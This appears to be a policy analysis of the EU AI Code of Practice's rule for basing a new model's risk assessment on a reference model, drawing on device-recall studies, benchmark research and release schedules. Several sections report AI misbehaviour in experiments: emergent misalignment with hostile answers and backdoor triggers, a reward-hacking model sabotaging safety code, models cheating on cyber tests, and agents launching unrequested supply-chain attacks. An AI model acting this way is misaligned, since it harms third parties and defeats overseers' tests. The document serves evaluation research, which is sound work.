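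The strongest evidence that a bad reference matters comes from *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in the medical journal *JAMA*. It examined 156 devices that manufacturers had recalled between 2017 and 2021 under Class I, the most serious category. Of the 127 with known predicates, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4) as devices descended from matched predicates with no Class I recall.

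This was an observational study, so it can't prove that the choice of predicate caused the recalls. Some types of device may be more dangerous than others, which would lead to more recalls in both generations. The sixfold figure is also relative, so the absolute risk could still be small. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.3% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices had a Class I recall.

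*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), a much larger study in the same issue of *JAMA*, found a weaker pattern. Of the 35,176 devices it covered, 11.4% had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none. But devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, which suggests that an old reference isn't necessarily a bad one. A long record on the market may reveal problems that haven't yet appeared in a new product.

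It is harder to say whether the 510(k) route as a whole is unsafe. In a 2011 review for the FDA, the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing it because similarity to an earlier device doesn't establish that a new one is safe and effective. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that 97% of recalled devices had used the route, but most devices do. Devices with full premarket approval, which requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices. Devices that need full approval are generally riskier to begin with, so neither figure shows what would happen if the same device took the other route.

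The analogy with AI fails in several ways, some of which favour the Code. Manufacturers can cite a device as a predicate even after its Class I recall, while a model loses its reference status once there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code also requires thorough internal testing of every new model, whereas many 510(k) applications contain little evidence of safety. And a company can withdraw a model from its own servers much more easily than surgeons can remove an implant, although it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

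Other differences make the Code's rule riskier. The FDA reviews a device before it goes on sale, but the AI Office doesn't approve comparisons before release. The newest predicate in the larger *JAMA* study was 3.6 years old on average, while an AI company could go through seven generations in a few months. Researchers can also learn from thousands of device recalls, whereas systemic risks include rare disasters, and nobody should wait for enough of those to test the comparison rule.

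### The case for keeping the rule

The main argument for the rule is proportionality, which the AI Act requires. If evaluators have spent a month trying to get dangerous biological advice from a model, another month testing a slightly cheaper version with the same safeguards would probably reveal little.

Campos gives the example of a company that trains a large model, Opus, and two smaller ones, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it can put most of the work into Opus. He somewhat overstates how much work this saves, because the smaller models still need internal tests and a Model Report. But he is right on his main point, that testing should concentrate on the model most likely to do something new.

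Qualified evaluators are also scarce. The Code covers cases where a company searches properly and finds none, so the drafters evidently expected shortages. If every minor version needed external testing, evaluators would have less time for models with new abilities, and companies might choose the fastest evaluators over the best. The rule also gives companies a reason to keep a new model's risks at or below the old model's.

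These benefits don't require chains. In Campos's example, Sonnet and Haiku both rely directly on Opus, the model that received the most thorough testing. A company can release ten models this way and save external evaluators ten rounds of work. Once a new model is materially more capable than the last one the evaluators tested, the argument about duplicated work no longer applies.

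## What experiments show about judging risk from benchmark scores

Nobody appears to have tested the comparison rule directly by measuring how much harm each model could do in pairs that pass it. Related experiments suggest that a higher score on a good test is a useful warning of greater risk, but that equal scores are only weak evidence of similar risk.

### How test conditions change a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

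The main difference was the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings as well, but the gap remains when the settings match:

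| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses are easy to mix up. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, exaggerated Astra's lead by comparing its 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Under the comparison rule, the same mistake could hide a new model's lead. If a company ran Astra as the reference model in the Provider Adapter harness and an identical successor in the Standard one, both at maximum effort, the successor would look 36 points weaker.

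Results on tests of dangerous abilities, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure, also depend on test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports that raising the limit on computation changes how capable models appear and how fast they seem to improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that Astra broke into on every completed run, taking a median of 42.6 hours. A one-day limit would have turned at least half of these successes into failures, and a light-weight benchmark would normally allow far less than a day.

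Scores also depend on how testers count refusals. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it counts refusals in some tests as successes, to get a cautious upper estimate of ability. The post suggests that this may have produced some of Astra's apparent gains in biology. Counting refusals as failures has the opposite effect, so a new model could look less capable only because it refuses more often. A company that changed its method between two models could therefore make the newer one look more or less capable, regardless of its actual ability.

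Testing both models with the same harness removes the most obvious error, but may not be enough. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with software designed for it. Because the Code has testers match the skill of likely attackers, a company needs to know what its new model can do with software designed for it.

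Choosing which score to use for the reference model is harder. Suppose evaluators judged a model safe when it could solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and with better software it later solves 60%. If the company uses 60% as the limit for its new model, that model can reach a level the evaluators never judged safe. The higher score is also a reason to ask whether the reference model's own risk is still acceptable. The company should therefore record both what the reference model could do when it was assessed and what it can do now.

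### Tests that are too easy

Tests of cyber-attacks show how a benchmark with little room for improvement can hide a real difference. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on three sets of cyber-attack tasks. Its Atomic Challenges are short and well-defined, CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with several stages, and FrontierCyber uses real software and devices in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

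| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Atomic: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |

The short tasks come closest to what the Code seems to mean by a light-weight benchmark, and they show the smallest differences between the models. Counting the tasks each model solved at least once even reverses their order. Astra solved 20 of 22 Atomic Challenges, whereas Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved all 22. Astra averaged 100% in the other two categories, so both of its misses must have been in avoiding detection. A company that reported only this count, or only the scores for avoiding detection, could argue that Astra was no better than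 Sol at cyber-attacks, even though Astra was more than twice as successful on the harder sets.

Tasks that are too hard are just as uninformative. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's "Elite" challenges, so the two would have tied at zero on a benchmark made up only of those.

Results on AISI's simulated networks show how quickly a useful test can become too easy. In The Last Ones, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it. On the harder Zero Energy network, Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

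Zero Energy is also an imperfect measure of real danger. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' security features. A network misconfiguration also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. These problems make it hard to say how Astra would do against a real company, but they don't explain why Sol failed under the same conditions.

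Comparing benchmark scores is least informative when the reference model already has a perfect score. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. If OpenAI used Astra as a reference model, every later model would pass on this benchmark, however dangerous it was. A related test, ExploitGym, could still reveal an improvement because Astra scored only 42.4% on it, compared with 30.3% for Sol, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

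OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen ExploitBench's problems in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol. Fresh tests like this deal with both problems, but they take work, and a company can't simply reuse an old result for its reference model. In Irregular's earlier evaluation, Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, while in the later one, which used a newer version of the benchmark, it solved 34 of 226.

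### Faulty tasks

Some benchmark tasks mark correct answers as wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A second OpenAI audit that year found many broken tasks in another SWE-bench set.

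Faulty tasks limit the score a model can reach by solving problems honestly. If 16% of the tasks reject correct solutions, two models may tie at around 84% even though one is much better. A model that has memorised the expected answers can exceed that limit, even if it is less capable. The hacking benchmarks used to assess cyber-attack risk may have the same problem, because they depend on automatic checks of complicated computer work, as SWE-bench does. A company should therefore read a sample of the failures before it treats a tie as evidence that two models are equally capable. Broken tasks are most likely to be among those that no model solves.

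### Behaviour that capability scores miss

How dangerous a model is also depends on what it tends to do, and training can change that without giving it new skills. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant put security flaws into code without telling the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

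The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect, because the effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared. The model then gave hostile answers only when the phrase appeared too, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed them.

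Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. None of this training teaches a model to build weapons or break into networks, so there is little reason to expect it to change scores on benchmarks of those abilities.

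These experiments deliberately used bad training data, and a hostile answer in a chat is much less serious than a systemic risk. An experiment at Anthropic came closer to how companies train models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked on tasks by itself, so a quick test made up of chat questions could have missed the problem.

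Such experiments also affect what a company can claim under the comparison rule. Before 2025, a developer could reasonably have said it didn't foresee that training on flawed code might make a model hostile in general. The effect is now well known, so a company that trains a new version on similarly flawed data has a known difference to investigate, even if every capability score stays the same.

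AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and considered the way companies train their models an important factor. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates in AISI's cyber tests as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Cheating can raise a model's score, so a benchmark of ability may partly measure the tendency to cheat.

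### Unrequested attacks in simulation

In September 2026 AISI compared OpenAI's models on a more dangerous tendency, attacking outsiders to reach a target. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave each model a hacking exercise with a defined target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. A model could attack outsiders by, for example, slipping malicious code into free software that the target used.

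The researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Other AI models simulated the computers, websites and people, so no attack reached a real target. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of this activity, were turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none, though it faced fewer scenarios.

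Differences in ability may explain part of this gap. Many runs ended because the model couldn't get past a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain an email address, and a more capable model is likely to get further. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and AISI thinks this may have contributed to Astra's behaviour. The figures therefore don't show that Astra is nearly five times as willing to attack.

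Adding one sentence to Astra's instructions gave clearer evidence about its tendencies. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early testing, it delivered malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the instructions also said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Astra's abilities were the same in both cases, so no score for hacking skill could have predicted the difference.

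Astra is also so much better than Sol at hacking that it would fail the comparison for cyber offence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 are a better test of the rule because their scores are similar, with both nearly completing The Last Ones. When AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from Sol. Ten runs is a small sample, and a fair comparison has to account for how often AISI tested each model. Still, the results suggest that two models can perform about equally well on a simulated network and behave very differently outside it.

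In other tests, Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra the company's most aligned model. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra may well behave better in everyday work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem. A company could support either conclusion by choosing the scenarios, so "no known difference" means little unless the company has tested the situations in which bad behaviour is most likely. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

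### Where scores do predict danger

The results for Astra and Sol also support the rule. Astra scored higher than Sol on every cyber benchmark with room for improvement, and it succeeded on the realistic network where Sol failed. The rule only has to detect such a difference, not predict its size, and a company that ran even a few of these tests honestly would have found that Astra scored higher.

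Short tests can also be informative. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks. On its expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, a long simulated attack, in 2 of 10 attempts, becoming the second model to complete it. AISI had also reported a significant improvement on such simulations for Mythos Preview. The models that scored highest on the short tasks therefore also did well in long attacks, although four models are a small sample.

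*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a general capability score for each of many language models, then checked how closely that score tracked the models' results on safety benchmarks. Models with higher scores generally knew more hazardous facts, as measured by the multiple-choice test WMDP. The link was much weaker for some other properties, such as bias. General scores therefore seem more useful for estimating a model's dangerous knowledge than for estimating its behaviour.

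This supports the comparison rule less than it may appear to. WMDP is also an exam, so the study mostly shows that models which do well on other exams do well on this one. The study also found the link across models of very different strength, and it may be of little help in separating nearly equal models, as the rule has to do.

A model may also improve sharply in one area and barely change in another. The LessWrong post on Astra's system card argues that Astra's biology results changed less than they would have if the model were a huge leap in every area. This is one commentator's reading, but it supports the Code's requirement to compare models risk by risk, using benchmarks relevant to each.

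### What the findings mean for the three tests

The experiments affect the three tests of Appendix 2.2 as follows:

| Finding | Test it affects | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harnesses, time limits and the treatment of refusals change scores | Benchmark scores | Weakens it unless the company controls these conditions for both models |
| Strong models tie on easy tests | Benchmark scores | Weakens it, and makes it useless if the reference has a perfect score |
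| Many benchmark tasks are faulty | Benchmark scores | Weakens it, because a tie may come from the faults |
| Narrow training can change behaviour broadly | Other differences | Weakens it if the company tests only abilities, but makes such training a difference that it should examine |
| Astra made more unrequested attacks than Sol | Other differences and risk scenarios | Shows why both need tests of behaviour under pressure |
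| Several cyber tests agree on which model is stronger | Benchmark scores | Supports it as a warning when the new model scores higher |
| General ability tracks hazardous knowledge | Benchmark scores | Supports it for large differences, but hardly for small ones |

None of these experiments measures how well companies foresee new risk scenarios. AISI designed its test of unrequested attacks after models had carried out similar attacks on real targets. A company that compared two models before those incidents might in good faith have left such an attack out of its scenarios, and the new model could then have passed. That omission would be much harder to defend now. According to Help Net Security, AISI considers past incidents valuable for assessing models, but thinks that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an urgent and unsolved problem.

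## How the rules compare with release schedules and published safety documents

From August 2025 to September 2026, OpenAI's main models came out between four and eighteen weeks apart. That is usually enough time for one four-week round of testing between releases. Releases came much closer together in autumn 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released several models within weeks. Google has openly relied on an earlier model's results for at least two models, but no public document shows whether it or anyone else has used the Code's exemptions.

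### Release dates at OpenAI

These are the main models OpenAI has released since the AI Act's duties began, along with its cheaper models from September 2026 onward. The later dates come from OpenAI's list of releases and, for GPT-6.2, from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

| Release | Date | Days since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
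| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | 27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 22 |

The table leaves out GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025 and would split the longest gap in two.

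The first six gaps between releases average 65 days, and the last four average 19. This difference overstates how much OpenAI has sped up, because the later rows include cheaper models. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra were 75 days apart, longer than most of the earlier gaps. According to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra arrived less than two months after OpenAI gave up on GPT-6.1 Astra. Without that decision, the gap would have been shorter.

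### Release dates at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic released three sets of models in September 2026, and Google released three models within nine days in November:

| Company | Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the company's previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | by 29 September | 7 at most |
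| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | at least 41 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September (limited access) | 28 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 41 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 6 |

The date for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from Tabbit's repost of its model card, the document in which Google describes a model and its safety results. Google released Flash models more slowly before the summer. It published the card for Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) followed in May, and Google then released three more Flash models by early September.

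Anthropic did the opposite with its strongest models, leaving 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, says longer testing periods and additional kinds of evaluation reflect the company's wish to pace its development, which she says "is not like pausing."

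### Testing and reporting at this pace

The shortest gap between OpenAI's main models was the 28 days from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4. If OpenAI had used the full 15-business-day delay, the GPT-5.3-Codex report would have arrived on 26 February 2026, 21 days into the gap. A round of 20 business days for GPT-5.4 would have had to start on the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

September 2026 was tighter still. Suppose OpenAI tested each release for 20 business days immediately beforehand and used the full delay for each report:

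| Model | Testing | Release | Full report due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August to 2 September | 3 September | 24 September |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 25 August to 21 September | 22 September | 13 October |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 to 28 September | 29 September | 20 October |

On 1 and 2 September, OpenAI would have been testing all of these models at once. From 29 September to 13 October, it would have owed the AI Office at least two full reports.

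None of this breaks the Code, which doesn't require a company to finish with one model before it starts testing the next. A large developer can test several models at once if it has enough staff and computing power. The harder requirement is to have the model nearly finished four weeks before release, because further training could make the test results out of date. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Sol, so the seven-day gap doesn't show that it tested the model for only seven days.

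Independent external evaluators may find overlapping releases harder to handle, since the same few organisations test models from several companies. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. If all three wanted the same evaluators for the four weeks before release, those evaluators had to divide their time among the companies.

The delay could also make the comparison rule harder to use. GPT-6 Astra would be a natural reference model for GPT-6 Sol, but if OpenAI had taken the full delay, its report on Astra would have arrived two days after Sol's release. To use Astra as the reference, OpenAI would have had to send that report sooner. A full delay for Gemini 3.7 Flash would have ended on 3 September, one day after Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's full delay would have ended on 22 September, the day it released Opus 5.5.

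### The six-month deadlines

No OpenAI flagship in the table remained the newest for six months, so the regular update, which applies only to a company's most capable models, may never have been due. By 7 February 2026, when GPT-5's report was six months old, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5 could still have needed the update if it was better than its successors at something that mattered for a systemic risk.

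That isn't necessarily a loss, since the AI Office should receive a new report with each new flagship, more often than twice a year. The problem is older models, which people may use for years. Once a model is no longer among the company's most capable, the company has only a general duty to update its report if the report is no longer sound.

Fast replacement also weakens the six-month limit for a model whose reference has lost its status. Suppose GPT-5.5 had relied on GPT-5.4 for one risk, and GPT-5.4 had lost its status on 1 May 2026. OpenAI would have had until 1 November to find another reference or complete the missing work. By then it had released GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the GPT-6 models, and it could have withdrawn GPT-5.5 without commissioning the external tests.

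But companies often keep superseded models on sale. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic won't retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. If Fable 5.2 relied on a reference that failed in early 2027, the six months would end while customers were still using the model, and Anthropic would have to act.

### If several releases are one model

All these calculations treat each release as a new model. Several releases may count as one model if they share a pre-training run, but developers rarely disclose whether they do.

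OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained the two models "with similar methods as GPT-6 Astra". This could mean a shared pre-training run, separate runs with the same recipe, or distillation from Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol, which is far too short to train a large model from scratch, but it could have trained the two Sol models in parallel.

Google based each Flash model from 3.6 to 3.8 on the previous one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) warns that the model's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some areas but stops at January 2025 in others, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The card for 3.8 Flash gives the same warning. This pattern is consistent with further training of an older base model, but doesn't prove that this happened.

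If several releases count as one model, fewer of them need a full risk assessment, but large changes still create time pressure. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 65.3% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, while 3.6 Flash completed 48.6%. On AutomationBench, a test of automating office work, they completed 30.4% and 17.0%. If Google had argued in its Model Report that 3.6 Flash was too weak to do serious harm, it would have had to reconsider that argument before releasing 3.7 Flash.

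The six-month update also becomes more useful on this reading. Suppose GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.5 came from one training run, and OpenAI judged each change immaterial. It would then have sent no update after any of those changes. The six-month deadline would still have required one by February 2026, because the exception for unchanged models wouldn't apply to a model that OpenAI kept training.

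A wider launch can require an updated safety report even when the model doesn't change. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide. It released no new model that day, but it had to update its report if the case for acceptable risk was based on a smaller group of users.

### Google's reliance on earlier results

The clearest public example of a developer relying on another model's tests is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). Google had assessed the larger Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework and found that it reached none of the critical capability levels, which Google DeepMind defines as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Because Gemini 3 Flash was less capable, Google concluded that "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro" and judged Flash acceptable to release.

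Google DeepMind made a similar argument nine months later in *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Its assessments had found no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" over Gemini 3.7 Flash in the areas its framework covers. It concluded from the earlier model's results that 3.8 Flash was also unlikely to reach a critical level, or one of the lower "tracked" levels that Google has since added.

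In both cards, Google assessed whether the new model would cross a fixed threshold, whereas the comparison rule in Appendix 2.2 requires that it be no riskier than its reference model. A model can become noticeably more dangerous and still stay below the threshold. Neither card's argument would therefore be enough for an exemption, although Google may have given the AI Office a fuller one.

The cards don't discuss any new risk scenarios, meaning new ways in which harm could come about. A cheaper model could create one even if it accepts the same kinds of input, because price matters for some attacks. Google describes 3.8 Flash as suited to running AI agents at scale at low cost, which would also appeal to criminals who want to attack thousands of companies at once. Google would have to explain why the lower price doesn't materially change the risk scenarios.

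The argument for 3.8 Flash comes closer to passing the benchmark test. Google's standard of no material increase is similar to the Code's, which lets companies disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. But Google published no scores for dangerous abilities that would let others check this. For Gemini 3 Flash, it relied on a general ranking, which can't rule out a higher score on one dangerous task.

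For other differences, such as safeguards, it matters which model the new one is compared with. The Gemini 3 Flash card compares the model's results on ordinary safety tests with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its argument about severe risks relies on Gemini 3 Pro. The test results therefore don't show whether 3 Flash refuses harmful requests as reliably as 3 Pro.

Google used 3.7 Flash for both purposes in the card for 3.8 Flash, which makes the comparison easier to follow. In languages other than English, 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash on an automated test of safety policies. Google called the change slight, and its staff found that the lost points were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor violations. The test covers general content rules, so it doesn't show that the model gives more help with weapons or hacking. But a company claiming an exemption for those risks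 should check whether people can get more of that help by asking in another language.

Gemini 3.7 Flash is also so close to Google's critical levels that, when it serves as the reference model, even a small increase in ability deserves attention. It stayed below those levels but reached the alert thresholds, which serve as early warnings, for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons tests, some experts got accurate and usable information for every step of both scenarios. Google still ruled out the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model to get certain details.

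The Flash models don't yet form a chain of comparisons. Google ran a full assessment of 3.7 Flash under its own framework, so 3.8 Flash is only one step from a tested model. A chain would begin if Google based the case for its next model on 3.8 Flash. Google's description of its evaluation approach, however, already relies on a chain of references. The 3.8 card refers readers to the 3.7 card, which refers them to the 3.6 card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the card for 3.5 Flash.

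### New tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic ran new tests for Claude Opus 5.5 even though it had released the closely matched Mythos 5.1 only three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also reports external testing. The company used Mythos 5.1 to interpret the results, not to replace them. Its findings suggest how the comparison rule might apply if Mythos 5.1 were the reference:

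| Risk | Opus 5.5 compared with Mythos 5.1 | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Equal or higher on every reported cyber evaluation | Fails unless every increase is minor |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Only modest differences in chemical and biological tests | Depends on the individual scores |
| Harmful manipulation | Slightly less capable of running a simulated influence campaign | Passes this test, but safeguards need checking |
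| Loss of control | Equal or slightly higher ability in AI research | Uncertain, because behaviour matters as much as ability |

The safeguards need checking because Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about influence operations less well than Opus 5 did. When it worked as an agent without its usual additional safeguards, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested. Access differs too. Opus 5.5 is generally available, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that only vetted users have direct access to Mythos. Two models could therefore fail the comparison for several risks even if their abilities are nearly equal.

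Claude Sonnet 5 looks like a better candidate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the model is much less able to carry out cybersecurity tasks than the company's current Opus models. Anthropic still published a separate system card with Sonnet 5's results.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy required a new full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (a measure that combines training computation with improvements in method) of the last model assessed. It also required one after six months of accumulated further training. A fourfold increase is far larger than the comparison rule allows, but the time limit prevented small changes from adding up indefinitely, which the Code doesn't clearly do for external testing. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

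OpenAI has sometimes published results for a later version as an addition to an earlier system card, as it did when it added GPT-5.2 to the GPT-5 card. That suits two closely related models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any tests, since the addition contained new results. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, that it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or its Model Report needs an update. These evaluations are separate from the full risk assessment, so they are not an example of the exemption either.

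### Late and missing cards in 2025

Before the Code existed, developers didn't always publish safety results on time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, roughly the delay the Code now permits for a full report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it wasn't a frontier model (one of the most capable available).

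OpenAI's explanation wouldn't be enough under the Code, because a model can exceed the computation threshold without being among the most advanced. But the Code wouldn't have guaranteed a public card, since it requires a public summary only in some cases.

Publication has since improved at the largest companies. The blogger thezvi noted that Google did better with Gemini 3 than with Gemini 2.5 because it provided a model card and safety results at release. Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are dated the day each model came out.

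It is hard to credit the Code alone for this, because much of it described things that some developers already said they did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the safety measures with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The study didn't assess whether the companies did what they said or complied with the law.

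California also has a transparency law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic wrote that the law requires developers of the most powerful models to follow practices such as publishing system cards. American law may therefore explain some of the documents that European readers now get.

### What developers say about following the Code

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes how the company follows the rules. It came out on 31 July, two days before the Commission could start enforcing them. OpenAI pointed to testing before release, system cards, outside experts and its two frameworks. It didn't mention sending the AI Office a particular Model Report, and it published no summary of one.

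The Frontier Governance Framework is more informative, because OpenAI presents it as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. Its section on Model Reports follows the Code closely but differs in ways that could matter:

- The Code requires an update at least every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the report every six months.
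- The Code's exception for unchanged models covers abilities, tendencies and access to tools. OpenAI mentions only abilities and requires the change to be material.
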